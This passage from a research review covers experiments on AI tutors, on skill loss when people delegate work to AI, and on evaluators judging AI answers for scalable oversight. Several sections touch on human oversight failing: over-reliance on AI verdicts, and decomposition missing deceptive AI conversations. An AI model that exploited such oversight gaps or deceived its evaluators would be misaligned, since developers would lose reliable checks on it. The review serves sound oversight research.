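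The 0.38 SD figure is the 6.15-point advantage divided by the standard deviation of students' gains (about 16.4 points), so it is not strictly comparable with the other figures.

A weak comparison makes a tutor look better. The GRE students who watched videos did not study during the hour, whereas the Tennessee comparison pupils still had mathematics sessions, and 14 of the 18 schools used other practice software in at least some of those sessions. A weak comparison cannot explain the Harvard result, because the comparison students there had a good class. A likelier explanation is that the test was narrow and immediate, as it was for some of the large effects of older computer tutors.

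Some of the benefit may also fade quickly. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let about half of them use ordinary AI chatbots. On a test without AI, the chatbot group scored 7.2 percentage points higher immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. The drop was proportionally smaller in standard deviations, from 0.28 to 0.21, because scores were less spread out on the second test.

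Some of the variation may also be due to chance. The confidence intervals from Sierra Leone and the 19 universities both include effects below 0.1 SD, so the true benefit in those trials could be as small as Khanmigo's.

The trials also differed in who benefited most. Beginners gained most from personalised practice in Taipei, but in Sierra Leone students who were already better at mathematics gained more from Gemini. The Sierra Leone team suspects that weaker students lacked motivation, reading skills or experience with computers. An AI tutor therefore can't be assumed to help a developer's least prepared evaluators catch up.

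### Students who do not ask for help

Low use limits how much a tutor can help. In the second year of the Khanmigo trial, 96% of the pupils in Oreopoulos and Low's analysis messaged the tutor at least once. But the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

Most of the messages contained little thought. About 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, 13% were replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer, and 9% were off-topic. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Among pupils with access, those who mastered more skills made more progress on the test, but those who chatted more did no better once the researchers accounted for skills mastered. The small effect is therefore weak evidence about what pupils could learn from Khanmigo if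 they used it properly.

Use was even lower in two school districts where Robinson and colleagues tested an AI reading tutor with young children. The children averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, instead of the planned two 30-minute sessions, according to LA School Report. Human tutors who encouraged the children increased their use of the AI tutor but not their achievement. Robinson explains in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that the children used the AI tutor too little to show whether it worked.

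Adults with a strong reason to learn may also use an AI tutor narrowly. Dartmouth's *AI Can Deliver Personalized Learning at Scale, Study Shows* (2025) reports that medical students who had a chatbot for their course used it mainly to check facts, especially before exams, and rarely for long discussions.

Teachers in Sierra Leone avoided this problem by building their lessons around the tutor. About 69% of students used Gemini for at least the intended 12 hours, and 97% of messages were part of conversations about the lesson. Each hour added about 0.016 SD, roughly twice the gain per hour in Tennessee, though the tests and comparison lessons were different. In Taipei, students with personalised practice spent longer on the platform and made more attempts than the others, though they completed no more problems. This extra effort could explain nearly all of their advantage, but Chung and colleagues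 caution that they did not assign effort at random. The Hechinger Report points out that the students had also volunteered for the course, and many were already highly motivated.

A developer can pay evaluators to train, but that may not be enough to get them to ask a tutor for help. The Tennessee pupils practised when their school required it but still seldom asked for help. Khan Academy's leaders have said that students often struggled to think of questions. A new evaluator could have the same difficulty, since someone who has never heard of selective dropout will not ask about it. In January 2026, Khan Academy made its tutor, Khanmigo, open automatically, but the Tennessee pupils sent it no more messages than before.

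Building the tutor's help into each exercise might work better. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a short experiment that varied whether students had access to an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. AI help made students more likely to get the next question right, but the gains on a test a week later were small and uncertain. Requiring three correct answers in a row did not by itself improve the later scores either.

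### Large averages in meta-analyses of ChatGPT

Some meta-analyses report much larger benefits than the long trials do. Wang and Fan (2025) combined 51 studies of ChatGPT in education and found an average effect on learning performance of 0.87 SD. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students Across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined 133 studies of language models and also found strong effects on knowledge and skills. It lists ten earlier meta-analyses, most of which cover research from 2022 to 2024. These reviews probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

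The studies behind these averages were often small and short. Chung and colleagues examined the 44 studies that Wang and Fan used for learning performance. They found that 31 had lasted eight weeks or less, and that a typical group had about 36 students. With two groups of that size, a difference has to reach about 0.46 SD before it is statistically significant at the usual 5% level:

1.96 × √(1/36 + 1/36) = 0.46

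If the true effect were 0.25 SD, a study of this size would get a significant result only if chance pushed its estimate to nearly twice that size. Journals that preferred significant results would then publish mostly exaggerated estimates, even if every researcher were careful and honest.

The averages are also harder to interpret because, as Li and colleagues point out, some earlier studies did not assign students at random and some tested students only while they still had AI help. Students can do better with an unrestricted chatbot and worse afterwards without it. Averaging many studies doesn't remove these problems, so the large trials with unaided exams are a much better guide to what evaluators could learn.

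### Professionals, advanced material and long-term memory

The participants in these trials were schoolchildren and students, including some in graduate courses, and none of the trials taught experienced professionals to judge work in an unfamiliar field. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* reviews three trials of AI coaching with the same gap, as all 281 participants were medical students with no surgical experience. Professionals might learn faster because they already know how to study and evaluate evidence. They might also gain less from a tutor, as the Taipei students with some knowledge of Python did.

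The trials also did not include material near the limits of human knowledge, where a tutor's mistakes would be harder to catch. The human tutors who checked LearnLM's 3,617 messages about school mathematics found only five factual errors. In the GRE experiment, however, students disputed about 11% of the answers that one smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, gave to its own quantitative practice problems. Some of these students were probably wrong, but an evaluator learning a new field would often have no way to tell whether the model's answer was correct. None of the trials tested what happens when a tutor deliberately misleads its students.

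There is equally little evidence about long-term memory. Northcutt and colleagues say that models improve so quickly that a tutor can be out of date before researchers finish a long study of what its students remember. Oreopoulos and Low found no trace of the first year's gains after the summer holiday, but those gains had been only about 0.02 standard deviations, too small for the trial to track over time.

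A developer could study retention by planting known errors in AI outputs and having two groups of its own evaluators practise finding them. One group would practise with a tutor, and the other would practise for the same time with only the correct answers. The developer would then test both groups on new outputs six months later. The results would still be useful if a better model had replaced the tutor by then, because the tests would measure what the evaluators remembered, not the tutor's ability.

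## Experiments on what people learn while AI does part of the work

Evaluators will mostly use AI assistants rather than AI tutors. Developers build assistants to get a job done, so anything evaluators learn from them will be a by-product. Researchers have measured this learning by letting some people use AI during a task, taking it away and then testing everyone. In most of these experiments the people who had used AI did worse on the test, but in one they did better and were still ahead a week later.

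### Learning a programming library with an assistant

The experiment closest to an evaluator's work involved software developers. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. All had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write a complete solution if asked.

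Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It tested whether they could find errors, read code and understand the concepts behind Trio, because people need these skills to supervise code that AI has written. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, a difference of 0.738 SD. (The raw gap, 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, is closer to 15 percentage points than 17.)

AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI completed it. The average times may therefore understate how much the assistant helped people finish.

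The gap in scores was widest on the debugging questions, probably because the AI users had less practice with errors. The median developer ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Some errors, such as starting an operation and never waiting for its result, came from misunderstanding Trio, and developers who fixed them alone had to work out the concept. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, so the comparison is only suggestive. But finding errors is most of an evaluator's job, so losing skill at it would matter more than losing other skills.

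### Ways of using AI that preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| What developers did with the assistant | Developers | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
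| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 developers in the first three rows averaged about 69%, as good as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. The two top scorers let the assistant write code, as the delegators did, but then questioned it about that code. They were in effect studying a worked example, which is a good way for novices to learn. Typing out the assistant's code by hand was not enough, since developers who did so scored no better than those who pasted it.

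These groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant. More capable or curious developers may have asked more questions and would have scored well anyway. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the study, says in its summary that the analysis does not show that how people used AI caused the difference in scores.

### Could faster work make up for learning less?

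In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less when they delegate, but disputes the finding about speed. About half the AI users retyped at least some of the assistant's code instead of pasting it, and he calculates that the rest were 25% faster than the developers without AI. He also objects that GPT-4o was out of date. This objection matters less, because GPT-4o could already write both programs correctly. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from newer agents, which do more of the work without being asked.

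Goedecke's more important argument is that people who learn less from each task may still learn more in a year if they complete more tasks. The experiment allows a rough check. The four developers who delegated everything took 19.5 minutes, against about 25 for those without AI, so they could have done 28% more tasks in the same time. Their quiz score was 42% lower. If the score measures what they learned from one task, they would have learned about three-quarters as much per hour:

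1.28 × 0.58 = 0.74

Some of each score must reflect what the developers already knew or could guess, and subtracting that would make the delegators' loss larger. But four people are too few for a reliable estimate, and delegating to a faster agent could save much more time.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and the developers had little reason to care about Trio. The researchers paid them a flat fee and asked them to work as fast as they could. Engineers who needed the library for their jobs might have asked more questions. But evaluators with a quota could easily behave like the developers in this study.

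The quiz came immediately after the work, so it could not show whether the gap would last. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) gives some evidence that it can last. Students scored 89% on a programming assessment with AI and 69% without it. Right afterwards, the AI group recalled less of the material, by 41% to 53%, and the gap was much the same 48 hours later, at 39% to 52%.

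### Mathematics practice with answers or hints

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two kinds of AI help on nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had GPT-4, either in a plain chat window or in a version instructed to give hints instead of answers. Teachers had also supplied the hint-giving version with correct solutions and common mistakes.

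| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain GPT-4 | 42% | 27% |
| GPT-4 with hints | 65% | 32% |

Plain GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17% of the comparison group's score. That loss was 5.4 percentage points, or about 0.2 SD, which is much smaller than the loss in the Trio experiment.

Students often just asked plain GPT-4 for the answer, and it was right only about half the time. GPT-4 might have harmed them by teaching them mistakes or by letting them avoid the work. The team's longer working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, compares problems on which GPT-4 made more mistakes with problems on which it made fewer. GPT-4's reasoning errors clearly lowered practice scores but caused no clear extra loss on the matching exam questions. The researchers conclude that students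 were harmed mainly by using GPT-4 as a "crutch", though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out some harm from its mistakes.

The hints largely prevented the loss but produced no gain, even though students who had them scored more than twice as well during practice as students with only books. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they had tested only one tool with "fairly simple prompt engineering" (*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, 2026). Some of the purpose-built tutors in later trials did better.

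Students misjudged how the AI had affected their learning. Those who had used plain GPT-4 did not think they had learned less, and those with hints believed they had done better on the exam. A developer therefore cannot rely on evaluators' own reports to find out whether an assistant is weakening their skills.

### Fractions and giving up

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar loss among adults and counted how often participants gave up. Their three online experiments had 1,222 participants. In the two experiments on fractions, some people had an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the solution to each problem, so they could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems, which people could skip without penalty.

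| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, which left a more skilled comparison group. In the second version, they checked everyone's skill before the AI was available. The loss in accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.20 SD, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The evidence that AI users solve fewer problems afterwards is therefore stronger than the evidence that they give up more.

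In the second version, 61% of the AI users said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well beforehand, so it is less likely that the gap arose because weaker people chose to ask for answers.

Most adults learned fractions at school, so these experiments measured practice and effort more than the learning of a new skill. The participants earned nothing for correct answers, and suddenly losing the assistant may have discouraged them. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so the decline they measured might disappear within hours.

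A small change in the assistant may prevent much of this harm. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) gave a similar fractions task to 704 British adults and told them that a test without AI would follow. Their assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only when explicitly asked. People who had used this assistant scored 62% on the test, and people who had worked without AI scored 65%. The difference was not significant, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a real loss.

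Some of the AI users also received a short message after each problem about how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their own practice. They asked for the full answer on about 12% of problems and scored about 66% on the test, compared with 17% and 60% for AI users who got no messages. Both differences were only just significant. Even with the messages, people did no better than those who had practised without AI.

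### Logic puzzles with a price on help

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) varied how much people used AI by deducting points when they asked it for help. The analysis covered 124 adults, who solved puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. A solved puzzle earned one point. Each request for help revealed the correct place of one object, with a deduction of 0.1 points for some people and 0.18 for others.

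| Help available in the middle phase | Average number of requests | Gain in correct objects per minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.95 |
| At 0.18 points | 3.3 | 1.66 |
| At 0.1 points | 6.7 | 1.32 |

People in all three groups improved, but those with cheaper help improved less. The difference between the group with cheap help and the group without AI is weak evidence by itself, because it would not pass the usual test of statistical significance. All three groups were equally accurate at the end, but people who had received cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those without AI.

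The number of requests did not predict how much a person's skill improved. The share of time they spent reasoning alone before asking for help was a better predictor. Each additional minute alone, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the final phase. This estimate was also barely distinguishable from zero, and people chose when to ask, so the time alone may not have caused the improvement. If it did, an evaluator who thinks about a problem before consulting the assistant will learn more than one who consults it immediately, even if both ask equally often.

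Wu and colleagues also tried to predict people's final scores from their scores in the middle phase. The predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for those who had not. A developer who promotes evaluators based on their assisted scores would overestimate those evaluators in the same way.

Penalizing requests for help may be too blunt a way to protect learning. In the fractions experiment by Maier and colleagues, some people earned fewer points if they asked for a full answer. They used the assistant less in general, but their unaided scores did not improve.

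### A gain that lasted a week

The main result in the other direction comes from Contractor and Reyes. In their experiment, students studied a new topic and wrote an essay on it with or without ordinary chatbots. Those with chatbots scored 0.27 SD higher on tests without AI, both immediately and a week later. This result is from the July 2026 version of the paper, whose figures differ slightly from the ones given earlier.

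Students with access to AI broke the rules of the first test more often, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for up to about a third of their advantage on that test. They also found that few students in either group had studied the topic between sessions.

Essay quality barely changed while students had AI. A week later, students wrote a second essay without it. Those who had used AI earlier scored 0.30 SD higher on style and 0.26 SD higher on relevance, but their advantage in overall quality was too uncertain to count as a clear gain.

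About half of the students who used AI worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and about a third had it do the work. Those who had AI do the work wrote first essays that were 0.54 SD better than those of students without AI, but this advantage disappeared in the second essay. Their gain on the knowledge test fell from 0.33 to 0.19 SD. For students who had worked with AI, the gain was 0.44 SD at first and 0.29 SD a week later. As in the Trio experiment, the students had chosen their own approach, and the groups were too small for precise estimates.

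### What separates gains from losses

Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments, which covered both purpose-built tutors and plain chatbots. On average, AI help improved learning by 0.18 SD. Losses tended to occur in settings where AI could do the practice for the learner.

The strongest evidence that this matters comes from the Turkish school, because the researchers, not the students, decided who got answers and who got hints. But the version with hints also had the correct solutions, so the trial did not isolate the effect of withholding answers. The fractions experiment provides further evidence, since the researchers also assigned its short messages at random. Comparisons between people who chose different ways of using AI are weaker evidence, but they support the same conclusion.

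The effect also depends on which skill the test measures. People who let AI solve fraction problems were then tested on solving fractions, so they had missed the practice they needed. Students who let AI draft an essay were tested on facts and concepts, and they were better prepared for that because they had spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. Their results might have been different on a test of composing an argument from scratch.

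An assistant can therefore safely do some parts of an evaluator's work. In the blood-pressure trial, an assistant that only finds the relevant sentence in the trial plan saves the evaluator time, and the evaluator gets a little less practice at searching. If the assistant also states which way the missing patients distort the result, the evaluator loses practice at making that judgement.

How people use the time AI saves them depends on whether they are trying to learn or to finish the work. Contractor and Reyes's students spent about 33 minutes on the task with or without AI, so whatever time they saved on writing went into studying. The researchers warn that students outside a laboratory might spend the saved time on something else. The developers in the Trio experiment were told to finish quickly, and the Turkish students' practice scores counted towards their grades, which gave them a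 reason to copy. An evaluator paid for each completed judgement also has a reason to copy.

A developer could deal with this trade-off by setting aside some items for learning. For example, evaluators might have to record and explain their own verdict on one item in ten before they see the assistant's. If an unaided judgement takes 20 minutes and an assisted one takes 5, the average time per item would rise by 30%, from 5 minutes to 6.5. Wu and colleagues recommend designs that encourage a first attempt, but their experiment did not compare such a design with help on demand, so nobody yet knows whether one item in ten would be enough.

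## Experiments with evaluators who judge answers with AI help

Setting aside some items for unaided judgement helps only if evaluators can get some of them right. Rein and colleagues (2023) measured how hard this is for people outside their own field using *GPQA*, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Highly skilled people from other fields got only 34% right, despite having web access and spending more than half an hour on each question on average. Guessing among the four options would have produced 25%, so the non-experts' gain over guessing was less than a quarter of the experts' gain.

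The question writers chose questions whose answers are hard to look up, so *GPQA* probably overstates the difficulty of an ordinary evaluation. Its non-experts also had to find the answer themselves, whereas an evaluator starts with an AI system's answer and its reasons. Checking these could be much easier, but the experiments so far provide only limited evidence that it is.

### An early success and a simpler explanation

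In 2022 Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment, using a language model that was weak by current standards. Some participants answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, many of which require specialist knowledge. Others answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes for each, too little time to read the whole story. Participants could question the model however they liked.

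| | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Published estimates for experts or readers without a time limit | 90% | 94% |

On average, people working with the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they had unaided. But these averages come from only four people per task, because the team excluded a fifth person from each group who scored far higher alone (84% and 89%) than the others. A sandwiching experiment needs participants who know less than the model, but excluding these people also made it harder to notice cases in which the model did not help.

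Participants hardly improved with practice. Their accuracy with the model rose by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work, even though they saw the correct answer after every question.

The participants believed that careful questioning had helped. For example, they asked for specific facts before asking for an answer, or restarted the conversation and asked about each option separately to see whether the model contradicted itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the data and suggest that a simpler strategy probably contributed to the result, in which people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

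A rough calculation shows how well this strategy could work. Suppose people either know an answer or guess among four options. To score 57.2% alone, they must know about 43% of the answers. If they accept the model's answer on the other 57%, and the model is right on 57.2% of those (its accuracy when simply asked the question), the combined score is:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.756

The participants actually scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck, since the model probably did worse on questions that people found hard, and better questioning could have made up the difference. Still, people could have reached this score without catching any of the model's mistakes.

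The number of messages is weak evidence about strategy, because a hard question may lead to both a longer conversation and a wrong answer. The reanalysis also found no such pattern for the stories, where participants often asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the text. This let them check the model's claims without prior knowledge.

If people relied on their own knowledge in the exam task, the advantage should shrink as models improve. Evaluators who correct a model only on familiar questions will not improve its answers once it can answer all of those questions correctly.

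### Questions on which people had little to add

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in fields where most participants had no specialist knowledge. In the first, 192 participants answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could talk to GPT-3.5 and knew that it was usually but not always right. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each participant's four.

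Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's direct answer.

Participants did worse than average on the questions the model had answered wrongly. Each participant had one such question, and they got 72 of the 192 right (38%), whereas random guessing would have got about half right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants had noticed contradictions in what it said or worked out the answer from its replies, so questioning exposed the error in about a fifth of the 192 cases. That share might be even lower with a model that was more consistent or was trying to deceive, because most of these successes depended on the model contradicting itself.

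Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, which was 73%, compared with 69% for the others. They did better than the others on questions the model had got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

Participants in the first experiment had about seven minutes per question and could not look anything up, so the second experiment allowed more time and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes doing research. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the freelancers also received six questions that GPT-4 suggested they investigate.

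People without these suggestions scored 74%, and people with them scored 73%. One reason for the lack of improvement may be that experts considered only about 40% of the suggestions helpful. A separate group of ten people who did their own research without AI also averaged 73%. Seeing GPT-4's answer therefore made no clear difference to people who could search the web, and 20 minutes of research did not let them improve on GPT-4.

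Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. If an explanation contains five true statements and one false one, a person who confirms two of the true ones may trust the whole explanation more. The effect persisted when the researchers offered the second wave of participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

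Seeing the AI's answer may also have made people's judgements more alike. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 4 to 6 percentage points in the groups that saw it, compared with 12 points among the ten people who did not. Two of those ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers with AI, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish the pattern, but a developer who shows every evaluator the AI's answer could lose the independent judgement of the best ones.

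Recchia and colleagues caution that their results apply only to the simple forms of help they tested and provide little evidence about whether scalable oversight can work in general.

### Evidence without a verdict

The experiment by Jain and colleagues is closer to the routine work of evaluators. Online workers judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. The team had screened these workers for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. Alone, the workers were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the team's AI fact-checker.

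The AI fact-checker split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as a measure of confidence. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority verdict of the human raters. The team used these sentences to test whether people could benefit from an assistant that was less accurate than they were.

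One group of raters worked alone, and nine groups each had a different form of help. Eight forms showed different parts of the fact-checker's output, and the ninth was a simple debate that showed two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. The table gives individual accuracy for five of the ten groups.

| What raters saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences | Effect when the AI's verdict was wrong |
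|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear loss |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | No clear loss |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | Clear loss |
| Arguments for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear loss |

Search results with selected quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy. This assistant handled the tedious search for relevant passages but left the conclusion to the rater. The debate result is weak evidence against debate, because the team had not trained the model to argue both sides and raters had twice as much to read as with the next-longest form of help.

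The last column of the table tests for over-reliance on the AI, which the overall averages hide. Unaided raters correctly judged about 61% of the sentences that the AI had judged wrongly. The team's statistical estimate implies that raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts correctly judged only roughly 42% of them. Raters who saw only a verdict and a confidence score also did worse on these sentences than unaided raters.

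The team had tried to prevent over-reliance by telling raters in the instructions that the assistant was still learning and could make mistakes, and by putting a warning on each display. In another test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The incentive made unaided raters more accurate on the sentences that the AI had got wrong, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still relied on it too much.

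Raters also took longer per sentence with every form of assistance than without it, perhaps because they read the extra material. The benefit was in accuracy, which was 91.3% overall when the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and people shown quotations judged the rest.

### When raters became more skilled

Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with raters from the same pool, who by then had more experience. Their unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1% in the earlier wave. On the 280 hard sentences, their unaided accuracy was 74.1%, about the same as the 73.3% that raters in the earlier wave had reached with quotations, the best form of assistance.

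The quotations no longer produced a significant benefit. The full output, including verdicts and confidence scores, now lowered accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. This resembles the expertise reversal effect, but a simpler explanation is that raters who are right more often have more correct judgements for a mistaken AI to overturn.

The team attributes the rise in unaided accuracy partly to practice, but the experiment cannot show how much any individual learned. The paper does not report how much time passed between the waves or how many raters returned. Raters worked in one-hour sessions and rated about 25 sentences per session in the first wave. They could do up to two sessions in that wave and three in the next, so someone who did all five might have rated about 125 sentences before the final wave. Some had also worked on a smaller study between waves or on other teams'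 fact-checking tasks.

A few hours of practice could plausibly explain a gain of this size. The increase from 75.1% to 82.7% is 0.46 in log-odds, which would take about five practice opportunities at the average rate in the course records that Koedinger and colleagues analysed. But fact-checking involves many skills, and those students had immediate feedback. Jain and colleagues describe feedback on a short comprehension quiz in the tutorial, but not on the ratings.

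Selection could also explain some of the gain. If people who found the task difficult or dull stopped volunteering, average accuracy would rise even if nobody improved. To separate the two explanations, a developer would have to test the same raters repeatedly on new sentences and track who leaves.

### More varied and more difficult tasks

Fact-checking suits people with a search engine, so the results may not carry over to other work. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested more than 420 online workers on 1,886 items, including specialist science questions, long documents and conversations that might contain deception. On the items in the main comparison, individuals averaged 43.5% and GPT-5-mini averaged 68.9%. The human majority verdict was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect method of choosing between the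 two could have added only about nine percentage points to the AI's accuracy.

The items included questions from *GPQA*'s "Diamond" set, which contains only questions that experts got right and most of the original non-experts got wrong. Individual online workers scored 38.3% on these, while GPT-5-mini scored 68.2%.

Xu and colleagues tested AI help on the items the model was least confident about. In one condition, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each.

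| Condition | Accuracy on low-confidence items |
|---|---|
| People alone | 28.4% |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 37.7% |
| People who saw the model's two likeliest answers | 38.3% |

The gain of 9.9 points came mainly from people adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on items where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the second increase was not statistically significant. Since the AI was right on 37.7% of the items, they contributed about two-thirds of the overall gain:

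0.377 × 17.4 = 6.6 of the 9.9 points

With this kind of help, people scored barely higher than the model alone. In the fact-checking experiment, people had been better than the AI on the items where it was least confident, so their judgments could improve the result. In this experiment, they were worse than the AI even on its least confident items.

In another condition, GPT-5-mini divided each item into smaller questions and asked people about the parts it was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long stories and by 10 points on a set of factual questions, but it failed on all three sets of items about deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller questions covered the subject of a conversation but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive. This is a serious weakness for oversight, because evaluators who answer every smaller question correctly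 will still miss a problem that none of the questions covers.

Other studies have found that novices using AI models can beat expert baselines but often do worse than the model alone. A high assisted score may therefore reflect the model's ability more than the evaluator's.

### A month of practice with a persuasive assistant

Most of these experiments measured assisted performance. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) also tracked unassisted performance over a month. Its 67 participants judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or made by AI. In each of three sessions, they judged four items, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and could then change their answers. Afterwards they judged new items alone.

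The chatbot searched the web and tried to persuade people who were wrong. It improved people's accuracy on the items they discussed with it by an average of 21%. But their accuracy at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot, did not improve significantly over the month. Their accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3% lower in week four than in the first session, and fell most for fake items.

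Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, points out that the study had no comparison group that spent the month without AI. The decline might therefore have other causes, such as boredom. The lack of improvement is also less surprising because each person discussed only 12 items. Learners in the practice records usually needed between two and a dozen attempts at a single component, and spotting fake news involves several components.

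The chatbot was also poorly suited to teaching in some respects. It was meant to change people's minds about a particular item, and the researchers had removed the items it misjudged, so participants could do well by agreeing with it and had little reason to develop their own method. The study shows that persuasive corrections can fail to build skill, but a tutor that explained how to check a picture and then gave people practice might do better.

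With four items per person, each session produced only 268 judgements at each stage. If these judgements were independent, chance variation alone could have hidden a learning gain of up to about eight percentage points.

### How to test retained skill

Trattner proposes a test that would avoid most of these problems. Researchers would first measure everyone's unaided accuracy, then randomly assign people to one of four activities:

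| Group | Activity |
|---|---|
| Answer first | See the AI's verdict and explanation, then judge |
| Evidence first | See the evidence and record a judgement, then see the AI's verdict and explanation |
| Practice without AI | Check similar claims using the same sources |
| No further practice | Spend the same time on something unrelated |

One to two weeks later, everyone would judge new claims without AI. The claims have to be new because people might otherwise just remember the answers.

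The test produces two measures. Trattner calls the first the epistemic transfer effect, which is the difference in retained skill between two groups:

transfer effect = later accuracy after one activity − later accuracy after another

The second is the tool-removal cost, which compares assisted and unassisted accuracy shortly after practice:

tool-removal cost = accuracy with the AI − accuracy without it

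Researchers must randomly choose which new claims people judge with the AI to measure the second fairly. If all the assisted claims come first, people may do worse on the unassisted ones because they are tired.

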